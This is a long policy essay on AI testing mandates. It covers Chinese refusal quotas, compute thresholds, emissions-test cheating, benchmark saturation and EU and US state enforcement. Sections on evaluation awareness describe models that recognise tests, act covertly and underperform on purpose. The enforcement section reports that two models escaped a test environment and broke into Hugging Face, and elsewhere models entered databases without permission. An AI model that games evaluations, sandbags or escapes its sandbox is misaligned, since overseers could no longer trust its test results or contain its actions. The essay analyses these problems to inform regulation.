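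A model that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second. The questions it has to answer include ones on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. Someone drafting a safety test elsewhere could copy this pairing without the political content. A test for help with biological weapons, for example, could include legitimate questions from medical researchers and limit how many the model may refuse.

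A sample of 1,000 is large enough to distinguish services just above the 90% line from those just below it. A service whose true rate of unacceptable answers on the question bank is 8% has about a 99% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 12% has about a 3% chance. But a service that only just passes could still give 100,000 unacceptable answers to a million similar questions. A regulator might tolerate that for mildly inaccurate answers, but not for working instructions for a weapon. Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples, as Kaur's calculation shows.

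The quotas are also less precise than they look, because each provider compiles its own question bank. One provider could write 2,000 easy questions and another 2,000 hard ones, and their scores would not be comparable. Each provider also interprets "acceptable" for itself, using human reviewers, keyword filters or classification models.

Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. It publishes the names of approved services but not their scores, so outsiders can't tell how many failed or whether the tests changed the models. The number of approvals does show that providers can meet the requirements and that fixed quotas did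 not prevent a large market from developing.

### Compute as the condition for coverage

Laws on frontier models use numbers mostly to decide whom they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York adopted California's language in March 2026 and that Illinois has a matching threshold.

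When President Biden's executive order introduced the figure of 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Maldonado also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection is right, a definition meant for a few systems would soon cover many more.

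Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 revealed the opposite error. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training on text. Kaplan attributes the result to better algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports that Kaplan also predicted that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

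The statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, observes that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more compute. This matters under SB 53 because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer and must meet the company-wide duties. The duties for each new frontier model would still not apply to a model below the threshold, however capable. A new company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have neither set of duties.

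Anthropic, which made the disclosure, also had its own proposal to defend. In June 2026 it had proposed a threshold of 10^25, limited to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October the technology investor David Sacks objected to a bill with a 10^25 threshold. Sacks said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A revenue or spending condition like the one in Anthropic's June proposal would answer much of that objection, since few startups earn or spend that much.

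Lowering the line tenfold would buy some time. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given ability by g every year, then a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 after

t = log 10 / log g

years. With a threefold improvement each year, that is about 2.1 years, and with a tenfold improvement it is one year. (Both rates are illustrations.) Anthropic's proposal itself acknowledges that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

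Legislators also have to decide what to count. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model inherits much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. A training threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses after training, which is much of the total for reasoning models because they work through a problem at length before answering. The count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nesov notes that older chips usually perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Two training runs could therefore use the same chips for the same time, and one would have twice the legal count of the other.

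### The case for a crude filter

The best reason to keep compute thresholds is that the alternatives are harder to use. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and so learn early whether the law will apply. Regulators can also measure and verify the figure. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and its result depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities.

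A threshold based on another number might not work better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). This measure can miss large gains from the later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index of overall capability (137 against 149). A legal threshold set between the two models' losses would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model by that index.

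Supporters of compute thresholds often defend them only as a first filter. On this view, a threshold needs to exclude, with little effort, the thousands of models that nobody needs to examine, and a closer look can then determine which of the rest are dangerous. Covering too many models is tolerable if the next step takes little work. Missing dangerous models is worse, because nobody examines them further. A filter should therefore have a low threshold or some other way of catching capable models that fall below it.

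Existing and proposed definitions differ widely on this point. The table draws on comparisons in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* and Maldonado's article. SB 1047 was a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Definition | Threshold | Can it cover a general-purpose model below the threshold? | Can a model above the threshold escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (interim definition) | 10^26 | No | No |
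| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10^26 | Yes, if it should perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024 | No |
| SB 1047, final version (initial definition) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Yes, if the developer made it by substantial further training of a covered model | Yes, if training cost $100 million or less |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, if the Commission designates it | Yes, if the developer shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models |
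| SB 53 | 10^26 | No | No, but the strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million |

The EU's threshold works as a filter, since officials can add models below it and exempt models above it. In SB 53, a similar threshold sets the scope of the law, so Kaplan's disclosure is much more damaging to the American definitions than to the European one. In theory, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have handled the problem best, because it compared new models' abilities with those of a fixed generation of models. But developers and regulators would have had to agree on which benchmarks to use and whether a model "could reasonably be expected" to match the older ones, which would have sacrificed some of the certainty that made a compute threshold attractive.

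### Which choices suit precision

Timing and reporting have been the least troublesome parts of testing mandates. A requirement to commission an annual audit and publish a summary is easy to understand, and it won't go out of date as models improve. New York's poor record on publication came from weak enforcement and doubts about what the law covered, which a vaguer deadline would not have helped.

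A law can define its coverage precisely if the definition depends on facts that someone outside the company can check. Outsiders can check revenue, and they can largely check training compute if the regulator can demand records, but they can't check how much weight a manager gives to a score. Even a figure that is easy to verify can be a poor guide to danger, and compute is becoming a worse one, so a law needs a way to cover capable models below its threshold.

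A formula for reporting results can last a long time. The impact ratio works the same way for a simple questionnaire as for a modern language model, because it measures what happens to applicants regardless of how the software works. Dangerous-capability tests have no equivalent formula yet, because they are meant to predict harm from performance on sample tasks.

Numerical pass marks are most likely to work where failures are common enough to count and no single failure is a disaster, as with unfair selection rates or unacceptable chatbot answers. Even for selection rates, the four-fifths rule has served mainly as a reason to investigate. None of these laws has tried a fixed pass mark for catastrophic capabilities, so their record doesn't support writing one into a statute.

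## When the developer or the model knows the test

A fixed pass mark gives a developer a reason to raise its model's score, and a published protocol shows how to do it. The score can then improve without the model becoming any safer or fairer.

The most direct way to game a known test is to tune the model to it. Suppose a law specifies 200 virology questions and blocks any model that answers more than 40% of them correctly. A developer could train its model to do badly on such questions without removing the knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

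Test material can also leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, because language models learn from huge collections of online text that include published questions and answers. If a model could answer half the questions in a test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. Such a leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but could make it look safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

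Finally, a system can behave differently when someone is testing it, so its score may be accurate only in the laboratory. Regulators of car emissions have faced both this problem and tuning, and the results are unusually well documented.

### Cars that did better in the laboratory

Until 2017, the EU measured new cars' emissions on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that a technician drove on rollers in a laboratory. The controlled conditions made results repeatable and comparable. In 2009 the EU set mandatory targets for carbon dioxide, with penalties for manufacturers that missed them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year before the targets and fell by about 3% a year afterward. Manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early.

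Emissions on the road improved much less. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, collected data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, from sources such as fuel-tracking websites and company fuel cards. Most of the authors work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. They calculated

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

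and found that it grew from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. An earlier edition, ICCT (2016), put it at 42% in 2015 and reported that it had more than doubled since 2009, the year the targets arrived.

Average official emissions fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, a drop of 30%. Adding the gap between official and road emissions gives road emissions of roughly 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a drop of 10%, or about a third of the official improvement.

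Tietge and colleagues attribute the growing gap to unrepresentative official figures. People who record their fuel use may not be typical drivers, but the researchers expect any such bias to be constant over time, so it would not produce a trend. Drivers' habits could also have changed over those years, but the 2014 edition of the study found that the gap jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model, whereas a change in habits should have affected old and new designs alike. Manufacturers could widen the gap without breaking the law by favouring technology that saved more fuel on the test cycle than in traffic.

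According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen broke the law by selling about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage health.

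The official test did not reveal this. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, raised questions about the cars' emissions on the road. Federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for certification tests. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims.

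Volkswagen's cars had passed the precise test but violated a broader ban on defeat devices, which the EPA defines as any device that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emission controls. Because the definition describes an effect rather than a technology, it can cover tricks that the people who wrote the test had not foreseen.

### Taking the test onto the road

The EU had begun work on a road test in January 2011, well before the scandal. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) introduced it after the Commission found that cars, and diesels in particular, emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. A technician fits portable instruments to the car and drives it on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, with at least 16 kilometres each of urban, rural and motorway driving. Traffic and weather vary, so the manufacturer can't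 prepare the car for an exact sequence of speeds, though it knows what kind of trip to expect.

The regulation also states that one road test can't cover all relevant conditions, and calls for further tests on cars already in use. Manufacturers must enable independent parties to test their cars, for example by supplying exhaust adapters.

Variable conditions and portable instruments made road measurements less exact, so the EU allowed a margin above the laboratory limit. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the European road test, manufacturers at first only had to report results, but from September 2017 a car could emit at most 2.1 times the limit for nitrogen oxides. Later stages cut the multiple to 1.43 and then 1.10. For a diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, that means 168, then 114, then 88. DieselNet also says the road test forced manufacturers to fit better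 exhaust treatment and greatly increased compliance under most conditions.

For CO2, the EU replaced its old laboratory test with a more realistic one, also run in a laboratory. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, report that the gap between official figures and German drivers' own records was around 37% for cars registered in 2016, under the old test, and about 8% in 2018, under the new one. The gap has since grown again. Fuel meters inside the cars, which give higher figures than drivers' records do, show a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. Excluding zero-emission cars, average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions fell by only 1%.

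Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap, which rose from 265% to 401% between 2021 and 2023. The main cause is a wrong assumption in the test about how often people drive on battery power. Manufacturers can benefit from this error without manipulating anything, which gives them a financial reason to defend it. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, but T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, reports in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that carmakers are lobbying to cancel the correction.

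### How soon benchmarks wear out

An AI benchmark can lose its value even if nobody cheats. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models from one another and their scores approach the highest level observed. They studied 60 text-based benchmarks, using the scores of the five best models on each, and calculated

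S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index S is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with statistical noise. On a 400-question test, top scores of 90% and 88% give an index of about 0.96 by their method, whereas 90% and 80% give about 0.45. (The method deliberately gives large tests less credit for their size than the usual formula would.)

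Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high. These included 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant, but when the researchers analysed all the factors together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

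In the earlier calculation with six frontier developers, an $8 million rule had to last about 2.7 years to pay for itself, and many benchmarks saturate sooner than that. A saturated benchmark can still help a regulator identify dangerous models if its pass mark separates them from safe ones. But when every new model lands on the same side of the mark, as OpenAI's models did on the virology questions, another identical result won't show whether all of them are dangerous or the test is too easy.

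The study gives less direct evidence on contamination. Forty of the benchmarks had documented quality problems, but this category combines leaked questions with mislabelled answers, unstable set-ups and other faults. Akhtar and colleagues do describe one case, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks that models often failed rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software projects in training. The benchmark could therefore underrate one model and overrate another.

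### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model scored highest.

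A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does. The researchers treat their results as an upper bound on what models would notice by themselves. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations used in the study came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) on two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, the older version identified 12.5% of evaluations and the newer one 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who relied on those mentions would have concluded that the newer version recognised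 tests less often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The models therefore represent the difference, but they may not use it.

There is some evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, and the rate at which it acted covertly changed. This effect can make a model look better or worse in a test than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because someone is watching, underperform on purpose, or behave badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences.

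Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to detect tests during training without its developer intending it. Li and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about tests during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. A ban on AI defeat devices would therefore cover a developer that deliberately trained a model to detect tests, but might miss one that did so by accident. To address accidental cases, the law would also have to require developers to check whether their models detect tests.

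### Publishing the law without publishing the questions

People who have to obey a law should be able to find out what it requires. A developer whose release the government might block has an especially strong claim to know the grounds in advance. But if the law requires every test question to be published, the regulator will soon learn little from the answers.

One compromise is to run mandated tests like school exams, where candidates know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. A testing mandate could publish the subject matter, the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring and the pass mark, but use new tasks for each test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend similar measures for benchmarks, including periodic updates and rotating hidden subsets of questions.

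When tasks are new, a model's score depends partly on luck. Suppose the pass mark is 40% and the model's true success rate is also 40%. With 100 randomly drawn tasks, its score will usually fall between 30% and 50%. With 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to about 37% to 43%. The law would need many tasks or a margin for error like the one in Europe's road test. New tasks also do little to stop a model from recognizing a test, because a task that no model has seen can still look like a test.

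A public body could keep the task bank secret and run the tests itself. This would be attractive in biology, where some questions may be dangerous to publish. But secrecy alone may not keep a test useful. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, the four benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as the 56 public ones. Four is a very small sample, however, and the study measured whether scores had bunched together, which can happen without a leak.

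Even when a custodian holds the questions, the developer could record them if the model runs on the developer's computers. The testing body would need to run the model on its own machines or verify that the developer keeps no copy. Secret tasks are also harder to challenge. Outsiders can examine a public benchmark for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, but a developer that fails a secret test may never learn that the test rejected correct answers or, in a danger test, counted useless ones as successes. Independent experts could review the tasks in confidence, and the custodian could publish tasks once it retires them.

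Neither approach helps if the evaluator makes too little effort to draw out what a model can do. A law could set a minimum, such as 200 hours (an invented figure) of work by qualified specialists with a given set of tools. It should not prescribe the exact prompts, because Li and colleagues found that questions selected for working well on one model could do little better than chance on another. They therefore searched for the best combination for each model, and a law could require the same kind of search. Hours are easy to count, but a developer that wants a low score can fill them with half-hearted work. Li and colleagues also recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its result. A regulator would then know when to be wary of good behaviour.

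Monitoring after release can reveal what the test missed. Since 2021, new combustion-engine cars in the EU have had to carry fuel meters, and the European Commission compares their data with the official figures. National authorities must also check those figures by testing cars already in use. The Commission is now assessing whether to adjust each manufacturer's official performance from 2030 to stop the gap between the official figures and the meter data from growing. This would remove much of the reward for tuning cars to the test, because a manufacturer would lose any gains that appeared only in the laboratory.

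AI regulators could do something comparable for frequent harms. A company that runs its own chatbot can sample conversations and compare the rate of unacceptable answers with the rate in the test, although privacy rules may limit this. It would probably get results faster than car regulators, whose latest fuel-meter data covered cars registered in 2023 when Díaz and colleagues published their report in June 2026. But there is no similar way to measure rare catastrophes, because someone planning an attack will try to hide it, and a developer can't observe how people use a model once they have downloaded its weights.

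### Picking the test under an open standard

Developers can also game an open standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that because there is so little agreement on what makes a good AI evaluation, developers can choose evaluations strategically, which makes the evaluations ineffective. A developer that must only "test adequately" can look for a test its model already passes instead of tuning the model to a test.

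A developer that can choose among tests may quickly find one that clears its model. Suppose that ten respectable tests exist and that each has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a certain dangerous model. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one test clears the model is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Real tests tend to share weaknesses, which would lower that figure, but the developer may also be able to vary the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, which would give the model more chances to pass.

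Under an open standard, but not a fixed rule, a regulator can reject a test that the developer obviously chose for its result. To do so, the regulator has to know what the developer left out. Requiring developers to register tests before running them and to report every result would help, and that requirement can itself be a precise rule.

Even after companies learn to game a fixed test, it still gives outsiders a common figure to check against real-world results. The ICCT could show a growing gap between official emissions figures and emissions on the road because every manufacturer had to publish the same measurement, year after year. If each had chosen its own test, there would have been no common official figure to check.

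## Requiring adequate testing and settling the content later

The frontier-model laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not specify a test protocol or a pass mark for dangerous capabilities. The three states let each large developer write its own testing policy and then require it to follow that policy. The EU requires testing that reflects the state of the art and leaves the European Commission and the courts to decide whether a developer's testing meets that standard.

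### Testing duties in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors, and its review of assessment results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests, since the law does not require any particular evaluation.

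By the time it releases a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. If it fails to follow its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law is therefore as precise as each company makes it. A developer that promises 200 hours of expert red-teaming has given itself a precise rule, while one that promises "appropriate testing" has given itself an open standard. Either developer can later change its framework. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the law doesn't specify what makes a justification good enough.

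New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies most of this. The final wording, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects, whereas California's law doesn't require detail. New York also raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make regulations.

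That office could probably specify how much detail a framework needs, since the Act lets it implement the law's provisions and consider further reporting requirements. A regulation that imposed a test with a pass mark would be easier to challenge, because the Act requires developers to disclose and follow their policies but doesn't require a particular level of safety.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its framework duty starts in 2028 and closely follows California's. But only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

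### What an Illinois auditor can check

The enacted text calls for "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frontier AI frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, that section also covers the public report on each model and the ban on misleading statements. The engrossed bill gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

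With that access, an auditor can check whether the framework covers all ten subjects, whether the developer ran the tests it promised, and whether the published summaries match the internal results. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls.

The auditor has much less basis for objecting to a weak test. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company didn't write, whereas an Illinois auditor will mostly compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own document. If one developer promises 200 hours of red-teaming and does 180, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does 20, the auditor has to consider whether the first developer's shortfall is a material deviation but may have nothing to report about the second. A developer that wants clean audits therefore has a reason to promise little or to promise vaguely. New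 York's demand for detail would help with vagueness, but New York doesn't require an audit.

The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a developer commits to following a named outside document, the auditor can measure the developer against that document. But a developer could describe its approach to such documents without committing to any of them.

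Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the objection that no such profession exists. The law gives one until 2028 to form. Companies also influenced the audit rules. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit addressed concerns from Anthropic, a state agency, Senate Republicans and the group Secure AI. The amendments didn't necessarily weaken the bill, since vague qualifications could have let in unqualified auditors.

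### The European duty and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it directly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Providers must conduct and document adversarial testing and use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act doesn't name a protocol.

The two halves of the quoted phrase can conflict. A protocol becomes standardised when many people agree to use it, which takes time, and by then the best evaluators may be using newer methods. NIST noted that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. For some risks, there may therefore be no protocol that is both standardised and up to date.

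The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) supplies some of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups. Signing is voluntary, but until a harmonised standard exists, providers must either rely on the Code or use other adequate means to show that they comply with Article 55.

The chapter on safety and security commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and gives examples of suitable methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. An appendix says that a rigorous evaluation should have a sound set-up and produce results that are reproducible and apply outside the test conditions. Evaluators should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and should guard against the model underperforming on purpose. They also need enough time, computing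 power and access to the model. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified.

The Code falls between drafts (b) and (c) of the three on biological weapons at the start. It covers how to test well in some detail, but it doesn't fix the tasks, the number of attempts or the pass mark. Signatories define their own tiers of risk and must justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. Regardless of what a signatory promised in its own framework, an official can still criticise its test for too little elicitation effort or for faults in its set-up, which an auditor in Illinois would have trouble doing.

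### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

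The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. A spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and the changes each company had made to its risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

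One of those incidents had shown how little officials knew unless they asked. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

Civil-society groups want the Commission to do more. An open letter from the Future Society and others, which Uuk summarises, calls on EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It argues that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

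That capacity is small. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If ten developers each released four models a year (both numbers are invented), the unit could spend nearly 11 person-months on each model. That would be ample time to read the developer's reports and repeat some automated tests, but it would cover little of the work if the unit had to run its own expert studies on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act does let the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

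### A developer drops a costly test

Suppose a developer has always run a $3 million uplift study on biological weapons before a release. For its next model, it runs a $50,000 benchmark instead and declares the benchmark adequate. (These figures are invented.) What a regulator has to prove depends on the law and, in the American states, on what the developer's framework promised.

| Law | Framework promised the study | Developer changed the framework first | Framework never named a test |
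|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A breach | A breach if the developer published the change late, failed to justify it or misled the public | A breach if the developer made a misleading statement |
| New York, RAISE Act | A breach | As in California | Possibly a breach, for lack of detail |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A breach, which the auditor should find | As in California | As in California |
| EU, Article 55 | A breach if the benchmark fell short of the state of the art | Same question | Same question |

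If the framework promised the study, the American cases are easy. The Attorney General compares the framework with the summary of assessments that the developer had to publish at release. If the summary doesn't mention the study, that is strong evidence of a breach, which the state can prove without a biology expert.

A developer that plans ahead can avoid this by changing the framework first. It would have to give a justification, and might write that the benchmark predicts the study's results well enough. To win, the Attorney General would have to show that this was materially false or misleading. All three laws also exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The best evidence would be internal, such as a message in which the company's biologists called the benchmark useless. Two of the laws protect employees who report violations or serious dangers,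 and New York's leaves that protection to other legislation, but a regulator can't count on someone coming forward.

The Illinois audit would give the state a second source of evidence, but it might come late. An auditor working annually might not examine a February release until the following January. The auditor would report that a developer had broken a promise, but not necessarily that it had chosen a poor test.

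The penalties may not deter the developer either. Dropping the study saves it $2.95 million, while the maximum penalty for a single violation in California is $1 million. Even if the Attorney General also proved that the developer made a misleading statement and won the maximum for both violations, the developer would still save money, leaving aside legal costs and damage to its reputation. In the EU, however, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million.

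Changing the framework would not protect the developer, but the Commission would have a harder case because it would have to establish what the state of the art was at the time of release. It could look at the Code, published research and other developers' practice. If every major competitor still ran uplift studies, the benchmark would look inadequate. If they had all switched to benchmarks, the developer could argue that it had followed the state of the art, so the whole industry could weaken the standard by switching together.

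The Commission could also have experts run the missing study. If they found that the model gave substantial help with weapons and the benchmark had missed it, this would be good evidence that the benchmark was a poor substitute. But the developer could reply that nobody knew this when it released the model. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so it too would want to know what the developer's scientists had said beforehand.

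### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues advise starting with principles, but they also want regulators and third parties to oversee closely how developers apply them, and governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. They base all this advice on seven assumptions, and events up to December 2026 are relevant to each.

Their first assumption, that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, still looks sound. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including cases where models exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Officials therefore know more about cyber risks than they did in 2024, but a test protocol written that year might have missed these incidents. The second assumption, that many safety practices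 are still at an early stage, also holds for evaluation, as NIST's remark suggests.

The third is that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They still have the closest access to their models, though outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute now do important evaluation work. The fourth is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which is hard to dispute when a company can save millions by dropping a test. This is an argument for having a law, but also against letting companies write its content without close supervision.

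The fifth assumption is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. In the EU, access has improved since August 2026, at least formally, but expertise still seems scarce, given the size of the evaluation unit. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to inspect a model or rerun a test.

The most doubtful assumption is the sixth, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. An agency that knows too little to design a good test may also fail to recognise a bad one. But assessing a test is often easier than designing one, because a reviewer can ask a developer to explain its method, compare it with a competitor's and look for gaps without inventing a protocol that suits every model. The Commission's first information requests may eventually show how well this works, but they are still too recent.

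The seventh, that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, is plausible for companies subject to the strictest state duties, since those companies have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Article 55 has no revenue condition, so it could also apply to a smaller company with less money for lawyers.

On balance the assumptions still favour flexible duties for frontier models, but only with the oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend. California's SB 53 adopts the flexibility with much less of the oversight. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own risk management and government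 bodies have the power to check their claims. They also write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. The statute's text is closer to ARI's description, since the state receives summaries and incident reports but the law provides no routine checks on their accuracy.

Legal scholars use the term "management-based regulation" for laws that make firms plan how to control their own risks. Food-safety law, for example, often requires a food processor to identify the points where contamination could occur, decide how to control them and keep records for inspectors. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, argue that this approach suits AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed guardrails. They compare the approach to a leash, which allows movement, and accept that it depends on human oversight.

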